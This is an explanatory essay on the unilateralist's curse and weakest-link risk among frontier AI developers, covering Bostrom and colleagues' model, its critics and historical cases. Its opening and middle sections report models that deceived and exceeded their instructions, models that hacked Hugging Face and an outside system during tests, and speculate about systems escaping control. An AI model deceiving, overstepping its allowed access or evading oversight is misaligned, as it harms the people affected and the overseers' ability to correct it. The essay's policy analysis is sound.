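# The unilateralist's curse and weakest-link risk among many AI developers

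## Many developers, and what one of them can decide for everyone

Several companies build AI systems of roughly equal power, and each decides largely for itself what to build and release. "The unilateralist's curse" and "weakest-link risk" both name a worry about this arrangement. If one developer can take a step that affects everybody, then the developer most optimistic about the step, or the one least careful in taking it, may set the level of danger for all the others, however cautious they are. Philosophers coined "unilateralist's curse", and "weakest link" comes from economists who study public goods. Some writers on AI conclude that a single project should do all of the most advanced work. Whether that follows is harder to judge than whether the worry is sound, and it depends on exactly how one developer's choice affects everyone else.

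For example, on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original instructions without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay, whereas the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

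Its competitors had not waited. Two days after the announcement, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that a new Google model equalled GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI then offered. A month later, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked another Google model first on its general index. Google gave both models to selected users only. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored a record 174 on an index that their research group, Epoch AI, compiles from many tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks.

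The comparison is limited because the testers measured these models against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, and outsiders can't rule out that the shelved model was better than some of them. The capability scores also don't show that the rivals' models were less safe than the one OpenAI held back. OpenAI's decision kept a model with a tendency to deceive from reaching ChatGPT users, but it did not stop the frontier, the highest level of capability anyone has reached, from advancing. Within eight weeks, customers could use stronger systems than any on sale in September, including one from OpenAI.

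### Models, weights and safeguards

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer runs it on enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer.

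Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run it, so the way a model is released matters a great deal. Most leading companies keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. The company can then use safeguards to limit harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what customers do with it, and protecting the weights against theft. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and can remove its refusals by altering them.

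Much of the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions vary in strictness. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and reserve "superintelligence" for something far beyond that. They note that a few people think AGI has already arrived. A trial by Epoch suggests that it has not, at least for office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

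### Who is at the frontier

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest current capability. As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Neon, and Hong found the same two at the top of Epoch's index. Five other companies are not far behind: Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) in the United States, and Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM) in China.

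The order depends a good deal on who is measuring. The website Arena asks users to choose between answers without telling them which model wrote which. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, summarised the votes for the second week of November. Google held the first two places, Meta the third, and Anthropic the other five of the top eight, while OpenAI had none. Such votes record users' taste more than a model's ability, and a new model joins the ranking only after enough people have voted on it, so OpenAI's absence probably means little.

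The three leading developers don't release the weights of their best models. Moonshot and Zhipu publish weights, and Alibaba publishes some. As a rough estimate, open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, but the gap is uneven. In the Arena votes, Moonshot's best models stood about 40 points below the leader, which means users would prefer the leader's answer in roughly 56% of direct comparisons. Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of longer knowledge work, in the same article that ranked Carbon first overall. Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser, a task that until recently required real expertise or special access to a frontier model.

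Pluralism and consolidation are two possible responses to these risks. Pluralism means that several independent frontier developers continue to exist, whether or not governments regulate them. Consolidation means merging frontier development into one project that alone trains the most capable models. By the count above, complete consolidation would require absorbing or stopping at least eight companies in two rival countries, and anyone else who could catch up in the meantime.

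### What one developer can decide alone

Building AGI or releasing a model involves a series of decisions, which differ in how far a developer can reverse them. Companies also treat these decisions separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different protections for research, use inside the company and public use.

Training is the easiest to reverse. OpenAI halted some of its training in August 2026, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two developments as background: models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and early evidence suggested that the first Astra model, then unreleased, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's rules class as "critical". Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause in frontier training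 efforts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the pause covered the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its scores guide the changes to its weights. A company that stops a run loses time and money, but it can resume later, or delete the weights and be roughly where it started, provided that the model has stayed contained and nobody has stolen a copy.

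Developers also use new models internally, often well before the public sees them. A company can withdraw a model from its staff at any time, but the model can affect outsiders before then. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company withdrew a model for long-running tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. Weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Meta disclosed in August that a model still in development had hacked another organisation's system. An outside testing company had misconfigured the test, which gave the model access to the internet, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity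 risks* (2026). Meta could correct the configuration but could not undo the intrusion, and the people affected had no say in whether Meta should run the test.

Release to customers is partly reversible. As long as the weights stay on its own machines, a developer can make the model refuse more requests, close an account or withdraw the model, and it can begin with a small group, as Google did with Argon and Carbon. But it cannot recall what customers have already made with the model, and competitors may have collected the model's answers to train their own models. Outsiders also have more say in this decision than in the earlier ones. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI had postponed its GPT-5.6 models for weeks after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity. This check is weak because the federal review of new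 models is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found that most measures for managing AI risk are also voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model in years (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted time for more safety tests and wrote that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published the model the following month. If it now found a serious fault, it could issue a warning and a better version, but every existing copy would still work.

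Publishing a finding is just as final, though people tend to overlook this because there is nothing to download. A developer that describes a new training method, or a new way of attacking software, gives it to every competent reader. Sometimes demonstrating a result is enough for others to reproduce it. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model does much better on hard problems if it learns to reason at length before answering. OpenAI withheld most of the details, but other companies had reasoning models within months, and Bogaart and colleagues date the start of faster improvement across the industry to about that time.

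When one developer publishes a model's weights or a method, it decides for everyone, including rivals that considered the same step and rejected it. That decision can't be reversed, whereas a developer that holds back can change its mind later, and its restraint covers only its own models. Training and internal use are mostly safer in this respect, but a bad enough accident at either stage would be just as permanent.

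### Four mechanisms

Many developers might be more dangerous than one for four reasons. First, well-meaning developers will still differ in their estimates of whether a step is worth its risks. If each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, which is the unilateralist's curse. Second, some protections are only as good as their weakest part, so the developer with the poorest safeguards determines how safe everyone is. Third, every project carries its own chance of catastrophe, and the chance that at least one goes wrong grows with the number of projects, even if all of them judge alike and take equal care. Fourth, competition can push each developer to accept weaker safeguards than it would without rivals.

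Writers on the subject often conflate these because a single event can fit more than one. The disagreement behind OpenAI's pause in August is an example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days earlier, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Two well-informed developers seemed to have judged similar dangers differently, though they may both have been right, since they were looking at different models behind different safeguards. But both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and robustness of such efforts would depend on market pressures as well as on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside the company.

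The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the two companies disagreed in good faith, they could share their evidence and would not need to merge. If market pressure was the cause, more evidence would change little, and they would need a rule that bound them both or an end to the rivalry. The summer's accidents raise the other two mechanisms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed security incidents involving their models within a short period, roughly as one would expect if each project runs its own risk. Having fewer projects or making each one safer would lower the total risk. But Meta's incident began with one contractor's faulty settings, and the obvious remedy for that is a minimum standard that even the least careful party must meet. A single merged project would run fewer separate risks, but it would presumably still hire outside testers and depend on their settings.

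## The unilateralist's curse

Suppose any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, changing the climate for everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to introduce what they call a unilateralist situation, in which each of several agents can, whatever the others think, take or block a step that affects them all. The curse is that such a group takes the step too often. The twentieth nation made the most favourable estimate, and one of twenty estimates is likely to be far too favourable, so the nation need not be greedy or reckless to take the step.

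### The model

There are N agents and one possible step, whose true value to everyone is V*. V* is positive if the step would do more good than harm, and negative if it would do more harm. No agent knows V*, so each makes an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, d, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The agents' errors are independent of one another.

Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. An agent holds back when V* + d is zero or less, which means that d is no larger than −V*. The chance that any one agent holds back is therefore F(−V*). For nobody to act, all N agents must hold back, and since their errors are independent, the chance of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one agent acts is whatever remains:

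P = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

Bostrom and colleagues use errors that follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a step is harmful, with a true value V* of −1, a lone agent takes it only if it overestimates the value by more than 1. The probability that it doesn't is F(1) = 0.841, so it holds back 84% of the time and acts 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that all hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time, even though each is as competent as the lone agent.

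For a good step, with V* = +1, the mistake would be for nobody to act:

| Agents | Someone takes the bad step (V* = −1) | Nobody takes the good step (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82% | 1 in 100 million |
| 20 | 97% | effectively never |

The two columns differ because a bad step is taken if even one agent misjudges it, whereas a good step is missed only if every agent misjudges it. Additional agents therefore make good steps less likely to be missed. Suppose a step is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. A lone agent gains 0.34 on average. Two agents gain the same, because the second agent adds as many good steps as bad ones. In this example, the average starts to fall with the third agent, reaching 0.21 with five agents and 0.02 with twenty.

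The chance of a bad step depends heavily on how large the harm is compared with the agents' errors. If V* is −2 instead of −1, five agents take the bad step only 11% of the time and twenty agents 37%. At −3, twenty agents take it less than 3% of the time. The curse is therefore mainly a problem with steps that informed people could honestly misjudge. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) proved in an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that the chance of a bad step approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it.

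### Why the highest estimate decides

Economists already knew a version of this problem from auctions, called the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the same oil field, each relies on its own estimate of how much oil is there, and the highest bidder gets it. If the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. This problem also gets worse as the number of bidders grows. But bidders seek their own profit and bear their own losses, while agents in a unilateralist situation are trying to do what is best for everyone, and everyone shares the loss.

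People don't seem to correct for this kind of error unprompted. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. Subjects bid for an item whose seller knew its value and could refuse the bid. If the seller accepted, the item was probably not worth much more than the bid. Bidders who allowed for this would have offered about 3.00, but the subjects offered 3.78 on average. In a version where overlooking this didn't change the best bid, they offered 2.03 against an ideal of about 2.00, so they were otherwise bidding sensibly. The danger came from a better-informed seller rather than rival bidders, but the subjects made the same mistake of not asking what their own success would imply. An AI company might do better, since it has more time and staff than a subject in an experiment.

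Bostrom and colleagues also call the curse the obverse of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the theorem for a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

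Bostrom and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about the group's average estimate. Strictly, it concerns majority votes, but the contrast holds either way. When the five agents face a step with V* = −1 and each has an 84% chance of judging it correctly, a majority approves it by mistake about 3% of the time, while at least one agent approves it 58% of the time. Only the rule for turning estimates into action differs between the two cases. As the group grows, the median estimate converges on the true value, while the highest estimate moves further above it. The highest of five estimates is too high by 1.16 on average, and the highest of twenty by 1.87.

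The curse doesn't require selfishness or bias. Every agent in the model pursues the common good and is as likely to overestimate an action's value as to underestimate it. Bias is a separate problem that changes the numbers. Even a lone agent is dangerous if all the agents are too optimistic, but the curse can help if they are all too pessimistic. Suppose everyone undervalues a good step, V* = +1, by 1 in addition to their random errors. A lone agent would miss it half the time, but five agents acting separately would all miss it only 3% of the time. In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues allow for such cases but think they may be rare.

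The curse is milder for steps that somebody can reverse, but it remains because undoing a mistake takes time and resources, the harm may come before anyone notices it, and agents who disagree may waste effort undoing each other's work. When a step is irreversible, agents that hold back can reconsider later, which gives the group more chances to go wrong. If five agents each consider the same bad step twice, and their second errors are independent of their first, the probability that someone acts rises from 58% to 82%.

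### When one agent can block

In the spoiler case, any one agent can block a step, so the group takes good steps too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. The mathematics is the same as when any one agent can take the step alone, but with the signs reversed. If five agents each have a veto, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and they block a step with a value of +1 in 58% of cases.

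The United Nations Security Council is a real example, because each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest presumably explains many vetoes, but members usually appeal to the common good and may sometimes be sincere. In 2011, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements and said the resolution would get in the way of peace talks.

A worldwide pause in AI development also has this structure, since any developer able to carry on could spoil it. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Spoiling a pause is the same act as pressing ahead alone, so this spoiler case is the original curse described in different terms. A treaty that gave every signatory a veto over new models would create a different problem, because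 the most worried government could keep a useful system from everyone.

### The rabbits and the hydrogen bomb

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner near Geelong, Australia, had rabbits sent from England so that he could hunt them. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Within fifty years their descendants had spread across the continent at about 100 kilometres a year, and they still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million annually, according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*. Bostrom and colleagues consider this one of the clearer cases of the curse. Many people were in a position to introduce wild rabbits, and only one of them had to judge the risk small for it to happen.

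Later evidence supports the story but doesn't fully support its moral. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared the DNA of 187 rabbits. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single closely related group, which the researchers traced to the 24 animals that arrived for Austin on Christmas Day 1859. However, colonists had been importing rabbits since 1788, at least 90 times before Austin did, according to the University of Cambridge. None of those earlier populations became invasive, probably because they were mostly tame domestic animals, whereas Austin's were partly wild.

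Others had released rabbits for seventy years before Austin without disaster, and the harm turned out to depend on which rabbits a person released. Austin was therefore hardly an outlier who did what more prudent neighbours had declined to do. The case looks less like the unilateralist's curse than like a long series of small gambles, one of which went badly wrong.

The hydrogen bomb case fits the model better. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, was preparing to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the bomb works. Bostrom and colleagues count four governments that were thought to know the mechanism at the time, all of which had kept it secret. The US government sued, and a federal judge granted an injunction, citing a "disparity of risk" (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected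 later, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

The two sides disagreed much as the model's agents do. Erwin Knoll, the editor, was convinced that publication would benefit the country by showing that its security didn't lie in secrecy. The Secretary of State thought publication would help more countries get the bomb. After reading the experts' statements, Warren concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions."

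The injunction failed anyway. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The government classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government gave up, and *The Progressive* ran its article in November.

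There were always more than four agents. Knoll told the public radio network MPR (1979) that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had written an article on thermonuclear weapons after a week in public libraries, though the court order prevented Knoll from saying whether it was accurate. The physicist Hans Bethe, on the government's side, believed that scientists outside the weapons programmes did not know the design. If Bethe was right, the group was small, but it was still larger than the list of governments. Restraining one member of a large group achieves little. In the model, removing one of twenty agents lowers the chance of a bad step from 96.8% to 96.2%. The newspapers weren't independent of one another, however, since the court case drew attention to the secret and gave people a reason to print it.

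It is also unclear whether publishing the article was a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open, and Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, though it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner.

### From the model to AI

In AI, the step must be one that a single developer can take and whose consequences affect everyone. Publishing a model's weights or a dangerous technique fits well. Training a system that might escape control also fits, if the resulting accident would be worldwide. V* is the value to humanity of somebody taking the step, compared with nobody taking it. It equals the medical, scientific and economic benefits minus the harm from misuse and accidents. The developer's revenue counts only as part of the general good.

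The number of agents able to act depends on the step. If only the eight companies counted earlier could take it, and V* were −1, the chance under the model that at least one would do so is 75%. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows V* for any real release. V* may remain unknown even afterward, since a release that caused no disaster may still have been a bad gamble.

Experts disagree enough for the curse to operate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), Yann LeCun, one of the best-known optimists, holds that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that developers can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. But the model treats all disagreement as error around one right answer.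 Two people could agree on every probability and still differ over how much risk of extinction a cure for cancer is worth, without either making the kind of error the model describes.

Developers also stand to gain privately, which the model leaves out. Axios points out that AI companies have spent years warning about their technology while the business of building it has grown enormously. A private gain works like an optimistic bias. Suppose it adds 1 to each developer's estimate of a step whose value to the world is −1. A lone developer would then take the step 50% of the time, and at least one of five would take it 97% of the time. This matters for consolidation because a single project with that much to gain would take the bad step nearly as often as five developers with no private stake (58%).

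Rendall and colleagues apply the term to AI more loosely, for a situation where the least cautious actor determines the outcome. Their usage includes developers who understand the risk and accept it, whereas the agents in the original model act only because they have misjudged it.

A more serious mismatch is that Bostrom and colleagues assume the step has the same value whoever takes it. Few developers believe this about AGI. Suppose a developer is certain that either it or its rival will build AGI, and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it gets there first and 20% if its rival does. By its own estimate, winning lowers the risk by ten percentage points, and that reduction matters more the worse the catastrophe would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a result of this kind and calls it the unilateralist's curse, but the effect is the opposite of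 the original. In the 2016 model, a developer that expects more harm is likelier to hold back, whereas here fear of catastrophe makes a developer race harder if it trusts its rival less than itself. Two rivals can each believe that they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe the similar case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was likely to be working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project. His error was about what a rival would do, so assessing the bomb itself more carefully would not have corrected it.

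Finally, the model describes a single yes-or-no decision, while developers approach AGI gradually, one AI system after another. Splitting a harmful step into smaller ones reduces the expected harm only if the developers' errors shrink by a larger factor than the steps do. For example, a step worth −1 could be split into ten worth −0.1 each. If the five developers' errors stay as large as before, someone takes each small step about 95% of the time, and the group ends up with nearly all of the harm. If the errors shrink in proportion, to a standard deviation of 0.1, someone takes each small step 58% of the time, and the expected harm is the same as from the single large step. If the errors shrink further, to 0.05, someone takes each small step 11% of the time.

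LeCun's case for gradual development requires something like that last condition, that each release teaches developers enough to judge the next one better. This is plausible for harms that grow visibly from model to model, such as help with fraud or hacking. It is much less plausible for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave without being stopped, because earlier releases would give little warning.

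## The principle of conformity and its critics

Bostrom and colleagues propose lifting the curse by changing how each agent decides. Under their principle of conformity, an agent acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should reduce its likelihood of taking or blocking a step alone "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse". "Ex ante" means before anyone knows how the step will turn out. A policy lifts the curse if a group whose members all followed it would take neither too many steps nor too few.

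The principle achieves little if only one agent follows it, since any of the others can still act.

### Sharing, adjusting and deferring

The simplest way to comply with the principle is for agents to pool their data and reasons, so that they may come to agree and the group can act on its best joint estimate. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational agents who start from the same assumptions can't disagree if their conclusions are common knowledge among them, but real people often disagree even after thorough briefings. Agents may also not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the disputed step. For example, a company deciding whether to disclose a new way of attacking software can't show it to all its rivals to get their opinion.

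An agent that can't consult the others can still lower its own estimate of the value of acting, as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than they think the item is worth. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so it should estimate the value of acting on the assumption that its initial estimate is the highest and everyone else has decided against it.

In Bostrom and colleagues' example, steps of this kind are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The agents' errors have the same spread, so on average half of any estimate is error, and an agent that estimates the value at +0.54 should expect 0.27. If there is one other agent, the first then assumes that the other's estimate was below 0.54, since otherwise the other would have acted. That lowers its expectation by another 0.27, to zero. The best threshold for two agents is therefore 0.54, and each should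 act only on a higher estimate.

The threshold rises to 1 for four agents and about 1.13 for five. If all five agents use the 1.13 threshold, the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 falls from 58% to 8%. But the group also misses a step worth +1 about 5% of the time, which it almost never did before.

To work out the threshold, an agent must know how many others could act, how much such steps vary in value, how large everyone's errors are and whether those errors are independent. It must also know that the others use the same threshold, because the right threshold depends heavily on theirs. If the other four act on any positive estimate, their inaction means that all four estimates were negative, and the fifth agent should act only if its own estimate is above about 3.3, which would happen in about one case in a hundred. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations,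 and note that real values seldom come as single numbers.

Their last approach is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would work. If only the tallest agent may act, the group is no more biased toward action than that person, though it also inherits that person's mistakes. In practice, agents could follow existing laws and customs where these would remove the curse. Scientific journals created such a custom in the early 2000s, when they agreed to screen papers that might help someone make biological weapons. Agents could also set up a new procedure, as American microbiologists did when they paused some genetic research in 1974, or hold a majority vote among those able to act. If they can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority in favour. Laws help less when an action affects the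 whole world, because the country that views it most favourably is the most likely to permit it.

### Would rational agents need it?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that the curse affects only agents who ignore it. The post applies a result from the game theory of juries. Each agent forms a favourable or unfavourable impression of a step that is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose there are five agents, their impressions are right 75% of the time, and each acts if its impression is favourable. An agent with a favourable impression should notice that its choice matters only if the other four had unfavourable ones, in which case the chance that the step is good is 1 in 28, so it should hold back. But if all five reason this way, nobody ever acts, so the others' inaction is no evidence about the step, and the agent should trust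 its impression after all.

Agents can escape this loop by deciding at random whether to act on a favourable impression. With fifteen agents, each one that has a favourable impression should act on it with a probability of about 15%. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, had already proved more generally that if identical agents who can't communicate adopt the best strategy they can all share, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

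The fifteen agents would still take a bad step 43% of the time, compared with 99% if each followed its own impression, and they would miss a good step 18% of the time. On average they would be wrong about 30% of the time, whereas a single agent following its own impression would be wrong 25% of the time. Armstrong thought it plausible that agents with different roles could do better than identical ones, and in this case they can, if fourteen of them leave the decision to the fifteenth. The post recommends majority voting, which does better still. It shows that well-meaning groups are not bound to go wrong, but also that ideal reasoners would benefit from a norm of deference.

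Evidence is mixed on whether real people reason like this. The post cites research in which companies bidding in US federal auctions behaved very rationally. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, found that many subjects took into account their vote being decisive in several versions of a jury game, but largely failed to in another.

Subjects did worse in Esponda and Vespa's *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014). Each subject voted red or blue alongside two computers, and the subject's vote counted only if the computers disagreed. Disagreement was a sign that blue was correct, so subjects should have voted blue whatever they believed beforehand. Between 50% and 80% voted wrongly, depending on how much feedback they received. In their 2012 draft, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, Esponda and Vespa reported that experience and hints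 didn't remove the mistake. But most subjects voted correctly when they could see the computers' votes first, according to *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022). *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) describes the same pattern among traders, who learned from a price they had seen but not from one they had to imagine.

Real-world experience may not help much either. *Cursed Rationalizability* cites an experiment in which construction managers, who bid for contracts in their work, fell for the winner's curse as often as students did. The researchers who ran it expected the mistake to be most common in new markets and in markets where participants come and go. Frontier AI is a new market, and a company may face its most serious decisions only once, so it would be unwise to assume that developers already correct for the curse. But developers can often see what their rivals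 have declined to release, which makes their situation closer to the version of the experiment that people got right.

### Armstrong's response

Stuart Armstrong returned to the subject when the final paper appeared. His *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. Armstrong argues that society already has many ways of catching one person's excessive optimism. For example, a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but warns of possible side effects should still pass it on, because later testing is meant to find such problems. Markets even rely on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong also doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet against the world's wishes, since countries have learned to negotiate over such things.

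Armstrong thought the curse matters most where these protections are missing: where there is a small chance of extreme harm, where regulation is weak, or where the technology is new. He thought future AI would meet all three conditions, though the AI of 2016 did not. He also argued that people disagree so much about extreme risks because there is little data, so each person's conclusion depends heavily on the theory they start from. In the model, this corresponds to larger errors, which make the curse worse.

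AI has since gained some protections, though they are mostly voluntary. The comparison with medicines also works only for some releases. Releasing a model to a small group of customers first is something like a trial, but publishing its weights skips that step. Armstrong thought that smaller companies needed to worry less about the curse because regulators could stop their products later. Regulators can do that with an online service but not with published weights, however small the company.

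### Ellsberg and other mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done harm if people had always followed it, because many advances began with someone who defied the majority. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on a secret Pentagon study of the Vietnam War, later known as the Pentagon Papers. The study showed that the government had known early on that it probably couldn't win. Ellsberg tried to persuade senators to make it public, and in 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing excerpts from his copies. Most people with the same security clearance presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good, so if Ellsberg had followed the principle by imagining a vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

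Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imaginary vote could include other people, such as the American public, many of whom might have wanted the documents released. This makes Ellsberg's leak compatible with the principle but weakens the principle, since someone who can choose the voters can usually find some who agree. The outsiders also hadn't read the documents. In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that insiders could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the contents, but the would-be leaker would still have to guess the answer.

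A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, had a better answer. Many of the officials who stayed silent had taken part in what the papers exposed, so they probably weren't judging the common good impartially. Other people's inaction is evidence against a step only to the extent that they honestly considered the same question.

Besides Ellsberg, the post lists Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis as beneficial unilateralists. It argues that dissenters already face enough obstacles, including loyalty to friends, punishment, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything, and that a general rule of deference would add another. It concludes that people who want to stop something should show what specific harm it would do. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) similarly suggests that people's instinct to conform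 may already cancel the curse.

Tubman rescued people from slavery and Schindler rescued people from the Nazis, but they are poor counterexamples because their opponents were not making honest errors about the common good. Semmelweis is a better one. In the 1840s he made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands, and deaths fell sharply, yet many of his colleagues rejected the idea. But he could try it in one clinic and stop if it failed, so his success supports unilateral action when the step is small and reversible, which is where the curse is mildest. The post also makes an exception for weapons technology, on the grounds that people already understand the danger.

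Bostrom and colleagues offer several explanations for the mavericks' good record. People may remember the successes better than the failures. Humanity may also have been lucky. If the separate gambles on science all depended on whether science was beneficial overall, they amounted to one large gamble, which happened to succeed. Or people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action.

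If the good record was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing the curse could make things worse, unless the deference has since faded. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have faded in science, where originality now wins prizes. It has probably faded even more among AI companies. Fear of punishment or disapproval may stop an employee from speaking out, but it does much less to stop a company whose investors want it to release first.

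### When deference becomes a veto

Some people who appeal to the curse have a cruder rule in mind, that nobody should act if anyone objects. This rule creates the spoiler case, so the group would take too few good steps. It also goes against the principle of conformity, which covers blocking as well as acting. An objector with a veto should consider the step's likely value given that everyone else favours it, and discount its own fears. A reviewer who can stop a publication alone has as much reason for self-doubt as an author who can publish alone. In practice, the author probably gets more criticism, because a harmful publication is easier to notice than a useful one that never appeared.

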